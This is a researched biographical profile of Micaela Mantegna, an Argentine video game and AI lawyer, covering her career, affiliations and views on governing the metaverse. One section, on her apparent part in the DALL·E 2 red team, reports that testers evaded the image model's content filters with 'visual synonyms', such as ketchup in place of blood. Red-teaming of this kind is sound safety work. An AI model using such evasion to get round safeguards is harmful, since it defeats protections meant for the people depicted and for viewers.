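# Micaela Mantegna: career and public views of an Argentine video game and AI lawyer

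## Who is Micaela Mantegna, and how did she become a video game and AI lawyer?

Micaela Mantegna is an Argentine lawyer, researcher and activist who works on video games, virtual worlds, AI ethics and copyright. She calls herself the "Abogamer", a word she coined by joining the Spanish for "lawyer" to "gamer". She gave a TED talk on the metaverse and wrote a 2024 essay for the Yale Law Journal arguing that copyright is the wrong tool for dealing with generative AI. She has been an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research center on the internet and society, which lists the essay alongside her comments to WIRED, IGN and the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

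Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing material. The metaverse is a persistent, shared virtual world, or a network of such worlds, that its promoters propose as a next stage of the internet. Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality.

Much of the public information about Mantegna's career is in speaker biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves. The biographies are broadly consistent but differ on a few important points, such as who founded an association and how large a part she played in a government plan.

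### From Patagonia to Buenos Aires

Mantegna grew up in Patagonia, in the south of Argentina, and got her first console at 12, according to *Micaela Mantegna, the World's First "Abogamer" Tackles Videogame Law*, a profile by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Game Changers 2021*, she joked that her first victory as a lawyer was persuading her parents that the hours she spent watching her brother play did not count towards her own screen time.

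Mantegna was already a legal professional in a small Patagonian town when a career in games still looked impossible to her. It is unclear where she earned her first law degree. Neither WIPO nor the conferences and institutions that publish her biography name the university or the year. *Micaela Mantegna*, an entry on the staff-profile website The Org, lists work in federal judicial secretariats at some earlier point, without a court or date. It also lists qualifications from Harvard Law School and the University of Buenos Aires but does not specify which degree came from which school.

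Mantegna told GamesIndustry.biz that she began researching the philosophy and ethics of AI because of a question in the video game series Mass Effect about whether intelligent machines, or "units", have souls. The science fiction role-playing series, which began in 2007, has a long storyline about such machines and the people who built them.

Mantegna, a Harry Potter fan, became interested in copyright through a lawsuit. In 2008 J. K. Rowling and Warner Bros. went to court in New York to stop a publisher from printing the Harry Potter Lexicon, a fan's encyclopedia of the books, and won. According to WIPO, the case showed her that legal expertise could help answer open questions about fan fiction and cosplay (dressing as fictional characters).

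She gave this tidy account long afterwards. The first dated step in her retraining came in 2016, eight years after the Lexicon case, when she enrolled in distance courses on intellectual property at the WIPO Academy, the agency's teaching arm. That year she also founded Geekylegal, an outreach project that explained law and technology policy through pop culture and later became a podcast. She has said that moving to Buenos Aires and a cosplay trip to the fan convention Dragon Con helped push her to change direction.

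In 2018 Mantegna completed a specialization in computer law at the University of Buenos Aires, with a dissertation on ethical algorithmic governance (roughly, how to keep automated decisions accountable), according to *Micaela Mantegna*, a Metaverse Safety Week speaker biography. She then joined the first cohort of a master's in intellectual property and innovation that WIPO runs jointly with the Universidad de San Andrés, a private university in Buenos Aires. WIPO lists her as a 2019 graduate. She turned her master's dissertation research on AI and copyright into her first book, *ARTficial*.

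Mantegna was writing about algorithms before she finished her training in intellectual property, and some years before image generators made AI and copyright a popular subject.

### The Google fellowship and teaching at San Andrés

Mantegna received a Google Policy Fellowship on algorithmic governance in 2017, between her WIPO courses and her Buenos Aires degree. Nearly every biography of her mentions the fellowship. According to the World Economic Forum's *Micaela Mantegna*, she earned it for creating a framework for governing algorithms.

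The Google Policy Fellowship was a placement rather than a prize for finished research. *Nueva edición del programa Google Policy Fellowship LATAM* (Recalde, 2017), Google's call for applicants, invited students to spend ten weeks at one of seven Latin American organizations, working on topics such as copyright, freedom of expression and the digital economy. One of the seven was the Centro de Tecnología y Sociedad (CETyS), which Google (2019) described as a leading research institution of the Universidad de San Andrés. Mantegna's biographies do not name her host. CETyS is the likeliest because she later worked there, but this is a guess.

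At CETyS she has taught AI governance and ethics, and both the World Economic Forum and Metaverse Safety Week give her the title of professor there. The Org adds legal and editorial work for the center. Her other teaching at San Andrés has been closer to her degrees: Metaverse Safety Week has her as an affiliate professor of intellectual property and innovation. In 2021 she helped the WIPO Academy teach a course for Latin American copyright offices, and she told GamesIndustry.biz that in 2022 she would be lead professor of a new San Andrés course on video game policy and industry. The World Economic Forum also places her on the teaching side of what it calls Argentina's first university course on neurorights, AI and ethics. (Neurorights are proposed legal protections for brain data and mental privacy.)

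Most of this comes from biographies and her own statements. The closest to an institutional source is WIPO, which runs the master's with San Andrés and confirms that she worked there as a researcher.

### Argentina's National AI Plan

The largest claim about her early career concerns her work on Argentina's National AI Plan, and sources describe her role differently. According to *Micaela Mantegna*, a 2022 speaker page from the law firm DLA Piper, the Argentine government invited her to collaborate on the plan by drafting its chapter on ethics and regulation. The World Economic Forum says she was the chapter's "lead drafter" in 2019.

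The *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, by the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología, dates from Mauricio Macri's presidency. Its opening credits list Macri, the minister, three other officials and a coordinator, Lara Medialdea. Mantegna's name does not appear there, in the discussion of ethics, or in the annex on how officials drew up the plan.

That absence is weak evidence against her. The annex describes 32 roundtables and more than 400 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Government departments wrote a starting document for each of the plan's 13 themes, then incorporated the results of the roundtables. Outside advisers helped on particular subjects, including regulation and the ethics of AI systems, but the annex doesn't name them. Mantegna may well have been one of them. The description "lead drafter" is harder to reconcile with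 a text that so many people contributed to, so the milder wording on the law firm's page is safer to repeat.

The chapter starts with how machine learning works. A system fits a statistical model to past data, so prejudice in the data can carry over into its predictions. Some errors are easy to see, as when camera software reported that Asian people in a photograph had their eyes closed. Others are hard to see because they concern a future that nobody can check yet, such as whether a convict will reoffend or a borrower will default. The drafters therefore put the decision of whether to automate a given area at all ahead of all the others.

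Much of the chapter is about intellectual property, which is less common in texts on AI ethics. Argentine law protects software as a literary work. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets owners control access to digital works with technical locks. The chapter warns that such protections can stop outsiders from auditing an AI system. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS tended to give higher risk scores to people who were not white, and trade secrecy kept a defendant from examining how it worked. The chapter also argues that copyright filters should not run without human judgment, because an algorithm that compares files cannot tell when a copyright exception applies.

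A copyright lawyer who had just written a dissertation on algorithmic governance could well have written those passages, but that background is weaker evidence of authorship than a named credit would be.

The drafters' proposed remedies included a National AI Observatory with an independent ethics committee. The observatory would prepare impact assessments for AI systems, publish recommendations and give non-binding opinions in disputes. They also wanted people who build AI to be trained in ethics and regulation.

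The ministry expected the president to approve the finished document by decree and detailed operational planning to follow. Macri left office in December 2019. It is unclear whether any president signed the decree or what became of the observatory, so the chapter is better evidence of what Argentine officials were thinking in 2019 than of any policy they carried out.

### What an "abogamer" does

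WIPO and the World Economic Forum both call Mantegna the world's first abogamer. She invented the word, but other lawyers had worked for game companies long before then.

Mantegna explained in the World Economic Forum's *What is an 'abogamer'?* (2023) that she coined the name to draw attention to the industry, craft and communities behind video games, because people hear "video games" and think of shooters. One of her examples was *That Dragon, Cancer*, a game that parents made about losing their child and that nobody plays to win. The name also covers several kinds of law. Game makers have to consider data protection and intellectual property, and online play adds the terms a company sets for its customers.

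Her early research was on streaming, where players broadcast their games to an audience. On a strict reading, this infringes copyright because the broadcast shows someone else's work. Game companies mostly let it happen, and she says this allowed two large industries to grow, streaming and esports. She calls streaming a "negative space" of intellectual property, a term for fields such as cuisine, jokes or tattoos where people keep inventing without enforcing the usual rights. She told WIPO that the work did not seem very relevant at first, but demand came once streaming boomed.

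At a September 2025 webinar at the Universidad Externado de Colombia, which Bravo Colina (2025) summarized in *Game Shield*, the organizers asked Mantegna what right a person acquires when buying a video game. She began by explaining that a game is a bundle of music, scripts and code, each with its own protection. Someone who buys a disc owns it and may resell it, because under the first-sale doctrine the copyright holder's control over that copy ends with the first sale. Someone who buys a download gets a license. The terms of service set out what the buyer may do, and software locks enforce them. Downloads usually have no second-hand market.

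She extended the point to preservation. If a company shuts down a game's servers because the game no longer makes money, players lose access and a piece of culture is lost. She cited Stop Killing Games, a movement that wants companies to leave players a way to keep playing games they have bought, for instance by letting them take over the servers.

Disputes between companies are the more traditional side of the field, and the one over Spintires, a 2014 game about driving trucks through mud, shows how bad they can get. Pavel Zagrebelnyy began the game while he worked for the studio Saber Interactive, then made a deal with a British company, Oovee, to turn his demo into a full product. Francis (2022), in *Read how ownership of the Spintires games became stuck*, summarizes a long IGN investigation into what followed, including an accusation that the version Oovee released contained Saber's code.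 Under an agreement that GamesIndustry.biz's *Saber Interactive accuses Spintires publisher Oovee Games of defamation* dates to 2016, Oovee owned the rights to Spintires and Saber got a license to make improvements. Saber also obtained the console rights in return for royalties, but another company, IMGN.pro, then said it had already signed for the console version. By October 2022 Saber was suing Oovee for defamation.

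IGN's reporter asked Mantegna how the parties might resolve the Spintires dispute. The Berkman Klein Center's *Stuck in the Mud* (2022) reproduces the passage in which she asked whether the game's market was good enough "to justify such expensive litigation" and recommended a private settlement that would let the parties exploit the commercial rights. She did not offer a view on who owned what.

The advice is sensible, but two facts weaken it a little. The game had sold millions of copies, so the companies had a reason to litigate. They had also tried a private agreement already, and it did not keep them out of court. A new one would have had to bind IMGN.pro as well and be much clearer about consoles.

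Mantegna also contributed to the second edition of *Mastering the Game*, a guide to business and legal issues for game developers. Her entry in Sheroes in Games' wiki on women in the industry links to the Twitter account @whoisgallifrey.

### Women in Games Argentina

Mantegna's activism began in 2018, according to WIPO's profile, when she went to a video game conference, noticed that every speaker was a man, and decided to set up a community for women in the industry. WIPO dates Women in Games Argentina to that year and says it has about 300 members. She has said she wants the association to become unnecessary.

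Others who were there remember Women in Games Argentina as a group effort that began later. The association gives 2019 as its founding year. 421's *WIGAR*, for which two members, Valeria Colombo and Ayelén García, spoke to the Argentine magazine, traces the association to a WhatsApp group of women who had met in the bathroom lines at industry events. Colombo, a programmer, also says in Globant's *Valeria Colombo* that she co-founded it with colleagues in 2019. In Womenize!'s *Luján Oulton* (2023), the curator Luján Oulton says she was part of its "founding movement" in 2020.

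Mantegna's own biographies for DLA Piper and the Sheroes in Games wiki call her the association's "founder", but those for GamesIndustry.biz and Metaverse Safety Week call her "co-founder". "Co-founder" fits the other women's accounts, and 2019 is the better founding date. The 2018 conference may still have prompted her, since an informal group can take a year to become an association.

She served on the board, and in 2021 the group held its first Festival Power Play, a conference with speakers from marginalized groups. She is no longer on the board. Colombo is now secretary, and the president is María Clara Cattaneo Esnaola, whom Mantegna thanked in 2021 as a fellow board member. The association, which 421 compares to a union, runs training and game jams (events at which teams build a small game in a few days) and surveys pay and working conditions.

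She received two honors in 2021, more for this advocacy than for her legal writing. Women in Games, an international non-profit for which she is an ambassador, named her its Outstanding Individual Ambassador of the Year, according to DLA Piper. GamesIndustry.biz, a trade publication, included her in Game Changers, its series of profiles of people and organizations working on matters such as diversity, accessibility and emerging markets. The Sheroes in Games wiki describes this as a place among the industry's 100 most relevant people, but the series does not rank people by influence.

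Of these biographies, only the same wiki entry lists her as a public policy adviser to ADVA, the association of Argentine video game developers, and it gives no dates for the post. She knew at least one person there, Florencia Fole, whom she thanked in 2021.

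## What has she done at Harvard, TED and other international bodies, and what are her roles now?

Mantegna joined the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard while she was helping to build Women in Games Argentina. Most of her other international titles came later, between 2022 and 2024. Almost all of them are memberships and fellowships rather than jobs, so they are better evidence of who invited her than of what she did there.

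### The Berkman Klein Center

Berkman Klein affiliates take part in the center's community, but the title doesn't make them Harvard faculty, and they need not be academics. Another affiliate, Jonny Sun, was a humorist and illustrator making a film for Fox Family, according to a 2018 news item on the Berkman Klein Center's *metaLAB (at) Harvard* page. Event programs often shorten Mantegna's title. The University of Geneva, for instance, put only "Berkman Klein Center at Harvard" under her name, which a reader could easily take for a professorship.

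In March 2021 the Berkman Klein Center described her as a "2020-2021 affiliate". The center still called her an affiliate in April and June 2023, so she must have either stayed on after that academic year or returned later. In June 2024 Chatham House, a British policy institute, also listed the affiliation as current.

Her main project there was the Video Game and XR Policy Working Group. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Micaela Mantenga* (the page misspells her surname), she started the group and was co-leading it when the biography was written. Metaverse Safety Week describes her as "leading" a Video Game Policy Group, presumably the same one. "Co-leading" is the more careful description, although neither biography names the other leader.

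It is hard to find anything the group produced. The center's page about Mantegna lists her press interviews and articles, but no report, event or policy proposal from the group. The group may have mainly held discussions, which would leave few records.

The closest candidate is a panel at the 2022 Game Developers Conference, a large industry meeting. GDC Vault's *A Brave New (Virtual) World* (2022) lists Mantegna under Berkman Klein, alongside Kurt Opsahl of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, and Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex, among others. They discussed who would control the metaverse and whether people could carry their digital property between virtual worlds. But the panel looks more like Mantegna's own project than the group's, because its title is nearly identical to that of a June 2021 Medium article in which she had defined the metaverse.

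### The TED Fellowship

TED, the organization behind TED talks, chose Mantegna as a fellow in 2022. It selects fellows for their achievements, the potential impact of their work and their commitment to building communities. The fellowship supports people rather than particular research projects, mainly through coaching, a network of other fellows and a chance to speak at a TED conference.

TED (2022) listed 20 fellows from 14 countries that year, including an exoplanet researcher, an Ethiopian choreographer and a designer of prosthetic limbs. Like Mantegna, Albert Cahn and Lam Ho were lawyers. Cahn campaigned against government surveillance in New York, and Ho placed lawyers inside communities that had little access to the courts. Gautam Shah also worked with games, and his company made digital experiences about wildlife conservation.

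TED described her as an "activist and video game evangelist" and singled out her work on rights and equity in virtual worlds. It did not mention AI or copyright, although she had already written a dissertation on both. Her talk that year was about keeping the metaverse from repeating the internet's mistakes. According to her later biographies, it has had more than 1.5 million views.

Mantegna's title of TED Fellow is best treated as an honor from 2022 rather than a current post. The fellowship has no obvious end date. TED counts more than 500 fellows across all its cohorts, and she still used the title years after her selection.

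### Testing DALL·E 2

Mantegna's biographies also credit her with helping to test DALL·E 2, an OpenAI system that turned written descriptions into images. According to DLA Piper, she belonged to its external red team, a group that probed the system for harms and failures before OpenAI gave more people access to it.

OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to do this in February 2022, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper by OpenAI staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), explains the company's methods and reports that it has used external red teams on its leading models since DALL·E 2.

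The white paper covers several models, so it is only a rough guide to the instructions that Mantegna's team received. Red teamers may get a description of the model and its safeguards, access to the model, and guidance on which risks matter most. They record their prompts, the model's responses, and the type and severity of harm. When OpenAI is looking for unfamiliar risks, it often lets testers explore freely. More structured tests start from a particular threat, such as someone trying to make political disinformation. The DALL·E 2 exercise was probably closer to free exploration, because few people had experience with such a capable image generator.

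One of the team's findings was that users could get around OpenAI's safeguards against the system making sexually explicit images by describing something harmless that looked similar. Ahmad and colleagues call these "visual synonyms". The same trick works for violence, since spilled ketchup can pass for blood. OpenAI strengthened its defenses before deployment.

The red team also advised OpenAI to limit the first release to trusted users, and the company did so. When Vox published its article, about 400 people had access, including OpenAI employees, board members and selected academics and artists. They could not use the system commercially. This release was more cautious than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text generator, which commercial developers were using while scholars were still testing it for bias.

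OpenAI published its own account of the risks in a system card, a document that describes a system's dangers and the measures against them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI, quotes the card's warning that people could use such models to make deceptive content and that the models could change how people judge whether any content is authentic. The card also used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants to illustrate gender and racial bias.

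Some of the problems had no complete solution. OpenAI tried removing sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, but the system then produced fewer images of women in general. The company also acknowledged that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers had wanted to release DALL·E 2 because competitors were catching up. The red team could influence how OpenAI released the system, but the team was working under commercial pressure for some form of release.

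By May 18, 2022, DALL·E 2 users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI was preparing to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Later that year, the company tried to reduce bias in pictures of people by changing how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that gave no race or gender. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were then 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Outside researchers suspected that the system was quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to the prompts, which would have left the model's own bias in place.

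It is unclear how much of this work was Mantegna's, because her biographies give no details of what she tested or found. The claim that she took part appears in DLA Piper's 2022 biography, on a 2023 speaker page from the DLD conference in Munich and on the University of Geneva's page, but the wording is nearly identical, so these amount to one source. Vox gave the size of the team without naming its members. Whether the system card names her is still unconfirmed.

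Her participation is still quite likely. She made the claim within months of the exercise, and DLA Piper's page linked it to OpenAI's document, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. She was also a sensible choice, since she had studied algorithmic governance and AI-generated art, and OpenAI lists law among the fields where it wants outside expertise. But the discovery of visual synonyms and the advice to restrict access came from a team of 23, and no evidence connects either to her personally.

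### The World Economic Forum and Chatham House

By November 2023 Mantegna was a member of the World Economic Forum's council on the future of the metaverse, one of its Global Future Councils of experts. She spoke at the councils' annual meeting in Dubai that year, on a panel about new kinds of work called "From Abogamers to Prompt Engineers". The first term comes from her job title, and the second means people who specialize in writing instructions for AI systems.

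Her contribution to the council's written work is unclear. A World Economic Forum profile from about 2024 credits her with contributing to "prominent global metaverse reports" but does not name any.

Her work for Chatham House is better documented. She served on its Responsible AI Taskforce, and in June 2024 the institute published her essay "An ethics framework for the AI-generated future" as the eighth chapter of *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). The collection was meant to answer questions about AI that Chatham House had gathered from its network of technology and policy experts in 2023. The other contributors included two Google directors and Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI.

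According to a paragraph on her essay's subject in the collection's summary, societies need ethical frameworks to choose which decisions to automate and when a human must oversee them. A system that recommends films needs fewer safeguards than one that makes parole decisions. Generative AI makes this harder because people may be unable to tell its convincing errors from reality, and unrepresentative data can make automated decisions unreliable.

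This resembles the ethics chapter of Argentina's National AI Plan, which also started with the question of whether to automate a decision at all and used predictions of reoffending as an example. The resemblance is consistent with her claim to have worked on that chapter, but it's weak evidence because criminal justice is one of the most common examples in AI ethics.

Chatham House's biography also lists her as a member of the scientific committee of the UAMetaverse Chair, but gives no start date or description of the committee's work.

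### Salzburg Global, metaLAB and the Datasphere Initiative

Mantegna's more recent biographies list three other affiliations. One is "Salzburg Global Fellow", a title that Salzburg Global, a non-profit based in Austria, gives to people who attend its programs. She attended an invitation-only program on art and AI from May 6 to 10, 2024, according to Salzburg Global's *Creating Futures*. Around 50 artists, technologists and others met in Salzburg after two online meetings. Small groups wrote a charter for AI ethics, a curriculum on AI literacy and a starter pack for creative work with AI across cultures. The organization does not identify who wrote which document.

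Mantegna objected there that copyright shrinks the public domain and concentrates power, according to Chung in *The Future of Creative Expression and Ethics in AI*. She proposed alternatives: taxation and a universal basic income, which would pay people whose labor copyright leaves out. In her 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, she had already called for taxes to redistribute the wealth from AI.

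MetaLAB is a research and production group for the digital arts and humanities. Its past projects include a room that played a laugh track whenever an algorithm classified a visitor's remark as funny. The group has had a partner at the Freie Universität Berlin since 2022, and its American side is part of the Berkman Klein Center's community. An affiliation with metaLAB connects Mantegna to the center even if her own appointment there has ended. It is unclear what she has worked on at metaLAB.

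By June 2024, Mantegna was a fellow at the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that works on how societies govern data. In a statement on its site, she calls for rethinking intellectual property as physical and digital life converge.

### Her current roles

The biographies disagree mainly about her affiliation with Berkman Klein. In January 2026, the website of Khoj, an arts organization in New Delhi, carried a biography that says she "has been" a Berkman Klein affiliate while serving on the World Economic Forum and Chatham House bodies. The next sentence describes her as "currently" a metaLAB affiliate, a Salzburg Global Fellow and a Datasphere Initiative Fellow. "Has been" can describe a role that continues, but the contrast with "currently" looks deliberate.

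A profile on The Org, online in November 2025, still listed her at Berkman Klein and metaLAB and on the World Economic Forum's council. Such sites often keep listing old jobs, so the profile is weak evidence that she was still at Berkman Klein.

The Khoj text may be older than January 2026, because it describes her second book, *Braindancing in the Metaverse*, as "upcoming" in 2025. The World Economic Forum's profile had given 2024 for the same book, so Khoj probably has the later version of her biography. Her Berkman Klein affiliation most likely ended after June 2024 and before she wrote that version.

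The Datasphere Initiative still listed her as a fellow in July 2026, although the text beside her name was out of date. There is little public sign of new talks or appointments in 2026. Her latest public appearance with a firm date is the Universidad Externado de Colombia's September 2025 webinar on buying video games.

The dates below are the latest at which a source supports each role, not the dates on which she left.

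| Role | Latest support | Likely status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasphere Initiative Fellow | July 2026, Datasphere Initiative | Current |
| metaLAB affiliate | January 2026, Khoj | Probably current |
| Salzburg Global Fellow | January 2026, Khoj | Continuing title after a 2024 program |
| TED Fellow | Selected in 2022, TED | Continuing title |
| Women in Games ambassador | November 2025, The Org | Possibly current |
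| Berkman Klein affiliate | June 2024, Chatham House; weaker support in November 2025, The Org | Probably ended |
| World Economic Forum metaverse council | About 2024, World Economic Forum; weaker support in November 2025, The Org | Probably ended |
| Chatham House Responsible AI Taskforce | June 2024, Chatham House | Probably ended |
| UAMetaverse Chair scientific committee | June 2024, Chatham House | Unknown |
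| Universidad de San Andrés | About 2024, World Economic Forum | Unknown |

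## What does she say about the governance of virtual worlds?

Mantegna expects virtual worlds to repeat the internet's problems and make some of them worse. Headsets collect more data about people's bodies than phones or laptops do, and a few companies decide what users may do, own and take with them. She wants governments and designers to address these problems while the technology is still easy to change. She has made this case mostly in talks and interviews, where she describes the problems in more detail than the remedies.

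### From the 2021 essay to the TED talk

Mantegna published an essay on the metaverse in June 2021, four months before Facebook renamed itself Meta. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Metaverse*, she defined it as an encompassing, persistent virtual world and asked academics, policymakers and digital rights groups to stay vigilant. HOLO's *The Metaverse* (2021) quotes what became the core of her later argument, that the governance problems would resemble the internet's but "sensors and devices connected close to the body" would make them worse.

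In her April 2022 TED conference talk, *How to stop the metaverse from becoming the internet's bad sequel*, Mantegna said the metaverse was "already on fire, and we haven't even built it yet". TED's summary gives unchecked surveillance as an example of what the metaverse might inherit from the internet, and describes her remedy as new laws "grounded in kindness and connection".

That phrase gives legislators little guidance, because it is harder to make a company be kind by law than to make it show people the data it holds on them. Mantegna had raised this difficulty three months earlier, on a panel about the ethics of the metaverse. She said that companies can comply with a regulation, but that ethical principles are only guidelines and "we are going to fail" without concrete applications.

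*Gamesbeat Panel on Metaverse Ethics* (Bye, 2022) is a transcript of that discussion, published by Kent Bye, who hosts the podcast Voices of VR and was on the panel. Mantegna's most concrete proposal there was stronger consumer protection for users of virtual worlds owned by a single company, because they otherwise have to accept whatever terms and conditions the company sets. She also wanted people to be able to move their digital belongings between worlds.

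Her third subject was access. She pointed out that about a third of the world's population had never been online, that a medium built on sight and sound could shut out people with disabilities, and that cheap headsets might make their users sick.

In 2023 she told WIRED that the metaverse was "not yet set". WIRED's *Save the Metaverse!* (2023) reports that she said at a developers' conference that March that "we already ruined one internet". The Berkman Klein Center's *The Internet Is Ruined. The Metaverse Can Still Be Saved* includes a passage from the article about harassment, biased algorithms, ecological harm, and surveillance and manipulation.

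The evidence for these worries is uneven. Harassment was already happening in virtual worlds, but the passage describes the metaverse's true ecological impact only as unclear.

### Why headsets make surveillance worse

A headset has to track its wearer's head and hands to draw the right picture, and some models also follow the eyes. Much of this movement is involuntary. Mantegna said on the 2022 panel that people cannot hold back data their bodies give off without their noticing. Jules Urbach, who runs the graphics company Otoy, said a company could work out what someone is about to want, show an advertisement that plays on it, and measure the reaction.

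Later research supports part of the worry. The lawyer Brittan Heller described some of it in December 2023 on a panel that Bye also transcribed, *Mission Responsible Panel Discussion with Polys Awards Ombudsperson of the Year Winners*. Each winner of the award, which is for work on the ethics of extended reality, picks the next, and Heller had picked Mantegna. Vivek Nair, a researcher at Berkeley, had shown that headset data could identify one person among 55,000, so removing names from such data does little to make it anonymous. This finding does not show that companies can read people's intentions from the data or use it to change their behavior.

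In 2022, Mantegna also discussed devices that read or influence the brain. Doctors call a device invasive if it goes inside the body. She suggested the terms "internal" and "external" for brain devices instead, because even a headband can invade mental privacy. She also argued that the software behind these devices would have the same bias and opacity as existing AI systems, which were already drawing inferences about people. She called this a problem of "magnitudes", meaning that there would be more of the same harms.

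GamesBeat's *The ethics of the metaverse*, a widely available version of her remarks, reverses part of her meaning. It quotes her as saying "the rights we already [surrendered]", but the editor supplied the last word. In Bye's transcript the word is "conquered", a literal translation of the usual Spanish for winning rights. She was asking for the protections people had already won online to apply in the metaverse too.

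She also said that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people access to their data and to the logic of automated systems, but not to the inferences drawn about them. That is too strong, because the EU's highest court ruled in the 2017 *Nowak* case, about an examiner's comments on an exam script, that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data. Even so, it is hard to ask for an inference you don't know a company has made.

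### Oligopolistic physics

Mantegna calls the power of companies over virtual worlds "oligopolistic physics", a reference to oligopoly, a market that a few sellers dominate. In her statement for the Datasphere Initiative, she writes that virtual worlds look limitless but have an "invisible architecture" that comes from data, business models and legal frameworks.

A company that runs a virtual world can make it impossible for people to stand too close together, as if by a law of physics. A government can forbid it, but then has to catch those who do it. The Datasphere Initiative's *Governance in the metaverse* gives the example of Meta's virtual world Horizon Worlds, where the company added a social distancing feature far more easily than governments enforced distancing in the pandemic. A software update can create or remove property just as easily.

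Business models add another constraint. Copying a digital hat costs almost nothing, so if only a thousand people can have one, the seller chose that limit. Mantegna and Marcelo Rinesi discuss this problem, which Rinesi calls "hardwired scarcity", in *The Anti‐Metaverse* (2023), an article for the journal *Architectural Design*. They argue that virtual spaces are as real as physical ones and that architects should help more people shape them. In a March 2024 speech, which Bye added to his recording of the December panel, Mantegna said that on its current path the metaverse would leave people "only as free as you can afford to pay".

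The American law professor Lawrence Lessig made much of this argument in the 1990s. He argued that software regulates behavior as law does, an idea usually shortened to "code is law". Mantegna adds an emphasis on intellectual property, which she considers missing from debates that are mostly about privacy.

The metaphor also has a limit, because a player can quit a game but can't opt out of gravity. A company's power over players depends on what they would lose by quitting, so "physics" is a better description of a world where someone has ten years of friends and purchases than of one she joined last week. At a roundtable described in TSE's *Exploring the metaverse*, the economist Martin Peitz similarly said that market structure would depend on which parts of a user's identity could move between platforms.

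### Who owns a costume when the server closes?

Suppose a player pays $10 for a costume in an online game, and the company later shuts the game down. She could still wear, lend or sell a T-shirt, but she only licensed the costume, as she would a downloaded game. She usually has an entry in the company's database that lets her account display the costume, while the company or its licensor keeps the copyright in the artwork. The entry is useless once the server closes, and any refund will depend on the contract and local consumer law.

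One proposed solution is to record her purchase on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Mantegna told the World Economic Forum that the metaverse could either follow Web3, the movement to build online services on such ledgers so that people own their data, or repeat the internet's business model of extracting data. The economist Scott Kominers argued at the TSE roundtable that Web3 makes it easier for people to take their assets elsewhere, which helps new platforms compete.

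The player would still have a token after the shutdown, but she might not be able to wear the costume. A second game would need to read the file and fit the costume to its own characters. Urbach said in 2022 that the industry was still working on a format that could carry an object between games with different physics and mechanics. The second game's developer would also need permission to show the first company's artwork.

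Mantegna calls this second requirement "legal interoperability", and it is her most useful contribution to the subject. It also weakens the case for the Web3 path, because owning a token doesn't by itself give someone the right to use the artwork in another game.

A law could require companies to let players use their purchases elsewhere after a game shuts down. But if a player had bought a costume of a character that the game company licensed from a film studio, the law would be giving away the studio's property. Legislators would have to decide whether to exempt such items, and if they did, companies could have an incentive to sell more of them.

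By December 2023 Mantegna was asking for "public metaverses" that are not run for profit. She acknowledged that governments might also spy on users. A public world would not close for being unprofitable, but it could lose its funding, and she did not explain who would pay for it.

### *Braindancing in the Metaverse*

Mantegna planned to develop the surveillance argument in her second book, *Braindancing in the Metaverse*. Its subtitle, according to Khoj, is *A Capitalism of Cognitive Surveillance*. The title probably refers to the Cyberpunk games, in which a "braindance" is a recording that lets someone relive another person's sensations and emotions.

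She previewed the book in 2024 at Sónar+D, the technology program of a Barcelona music festival. Sónar's *Understanding rights and ethics in the metaverse with the ‘Abogamer’* describes the book's theme as how AI and the metaverse are being made to serve surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behavior. "Cognitive" surveillance presumably extends this from what people do to what they think and feel. The book was delayed from 2024 to 2025, and it is unclear whether it has come out.

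### Is she regulating a product that barely exists?

The metaverse has done badly since her TED talk. WIRED wrote in 2023 that its future looked "shakier than ever" and that Meta's platform had failed to become popular. *The Metaverse Does Not Exist (Yet)*, an Italian paper from 2024, argues that the products sold as the metaverse are separate from one another and far from what the word originally meant. The Berkman Klein Center now lists its metaverse project as past. In January 2026 Meta cut jobs in its virtual reality division and closed several game studios, while moving investment towards wearables such as smart glasses.

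In the same month as Mantegna's talk, ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, warned against rushing to regulate the metaverse. It argued that some problems might not be recognizable until the technology matured, and that platforms free to experiment would be best placed to solve them. It opposed restricting the use of algorithms or weakening the rules that protect platforms from liability for what their users do.

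Mantegna told WIRED that people will misuse any technology, so it is crucial to start thinking early about how. That is milder than calling for detailed rules early, and ITIF also considered scrutiny essential. She and ITIF differ more on how much anyone can know in advance. Mantegna believes the metaverse's problems are mostly those of the internet, in which case there is no need to wait for them to appear.

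Her argument is stronger on surveillance and ownership, where the harms were familiar and rules need not mention the metaverse. A right to see inferences, for example, would be useful even if nobody wore a headset. ITIF's caution makes more sense for rules about how virtual worlds should connect, because legislators writing them in 2022 would have been planning for a network of worlds that companies never built.

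### Smart glasses, neural devices and AI companions

Her concern about body data applies to the headsets people still use and, with smart glasses, to people who never bought the product. On the 2023 panel, Bye warned about AI assistants that record everything from the wearer's point of view, including what other people do. Mantegna drew a comparison with Star Trek, where even the villains aboard the Enterprise never assume that the ship's computer is spying on them.

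The panel disagreed on how far existing law covers such devices. Heller said that Daniel Leufer, a digital rights analyst, believed the GDPR already covered the data in question, but that she disagreed. The United States had no general federal privacy law, only a patchwork of state laws. Avi Bar-Zeev, a veteran virtual reality developer, thought health privacy rules should apply once a company uses eye movements to detect disease.

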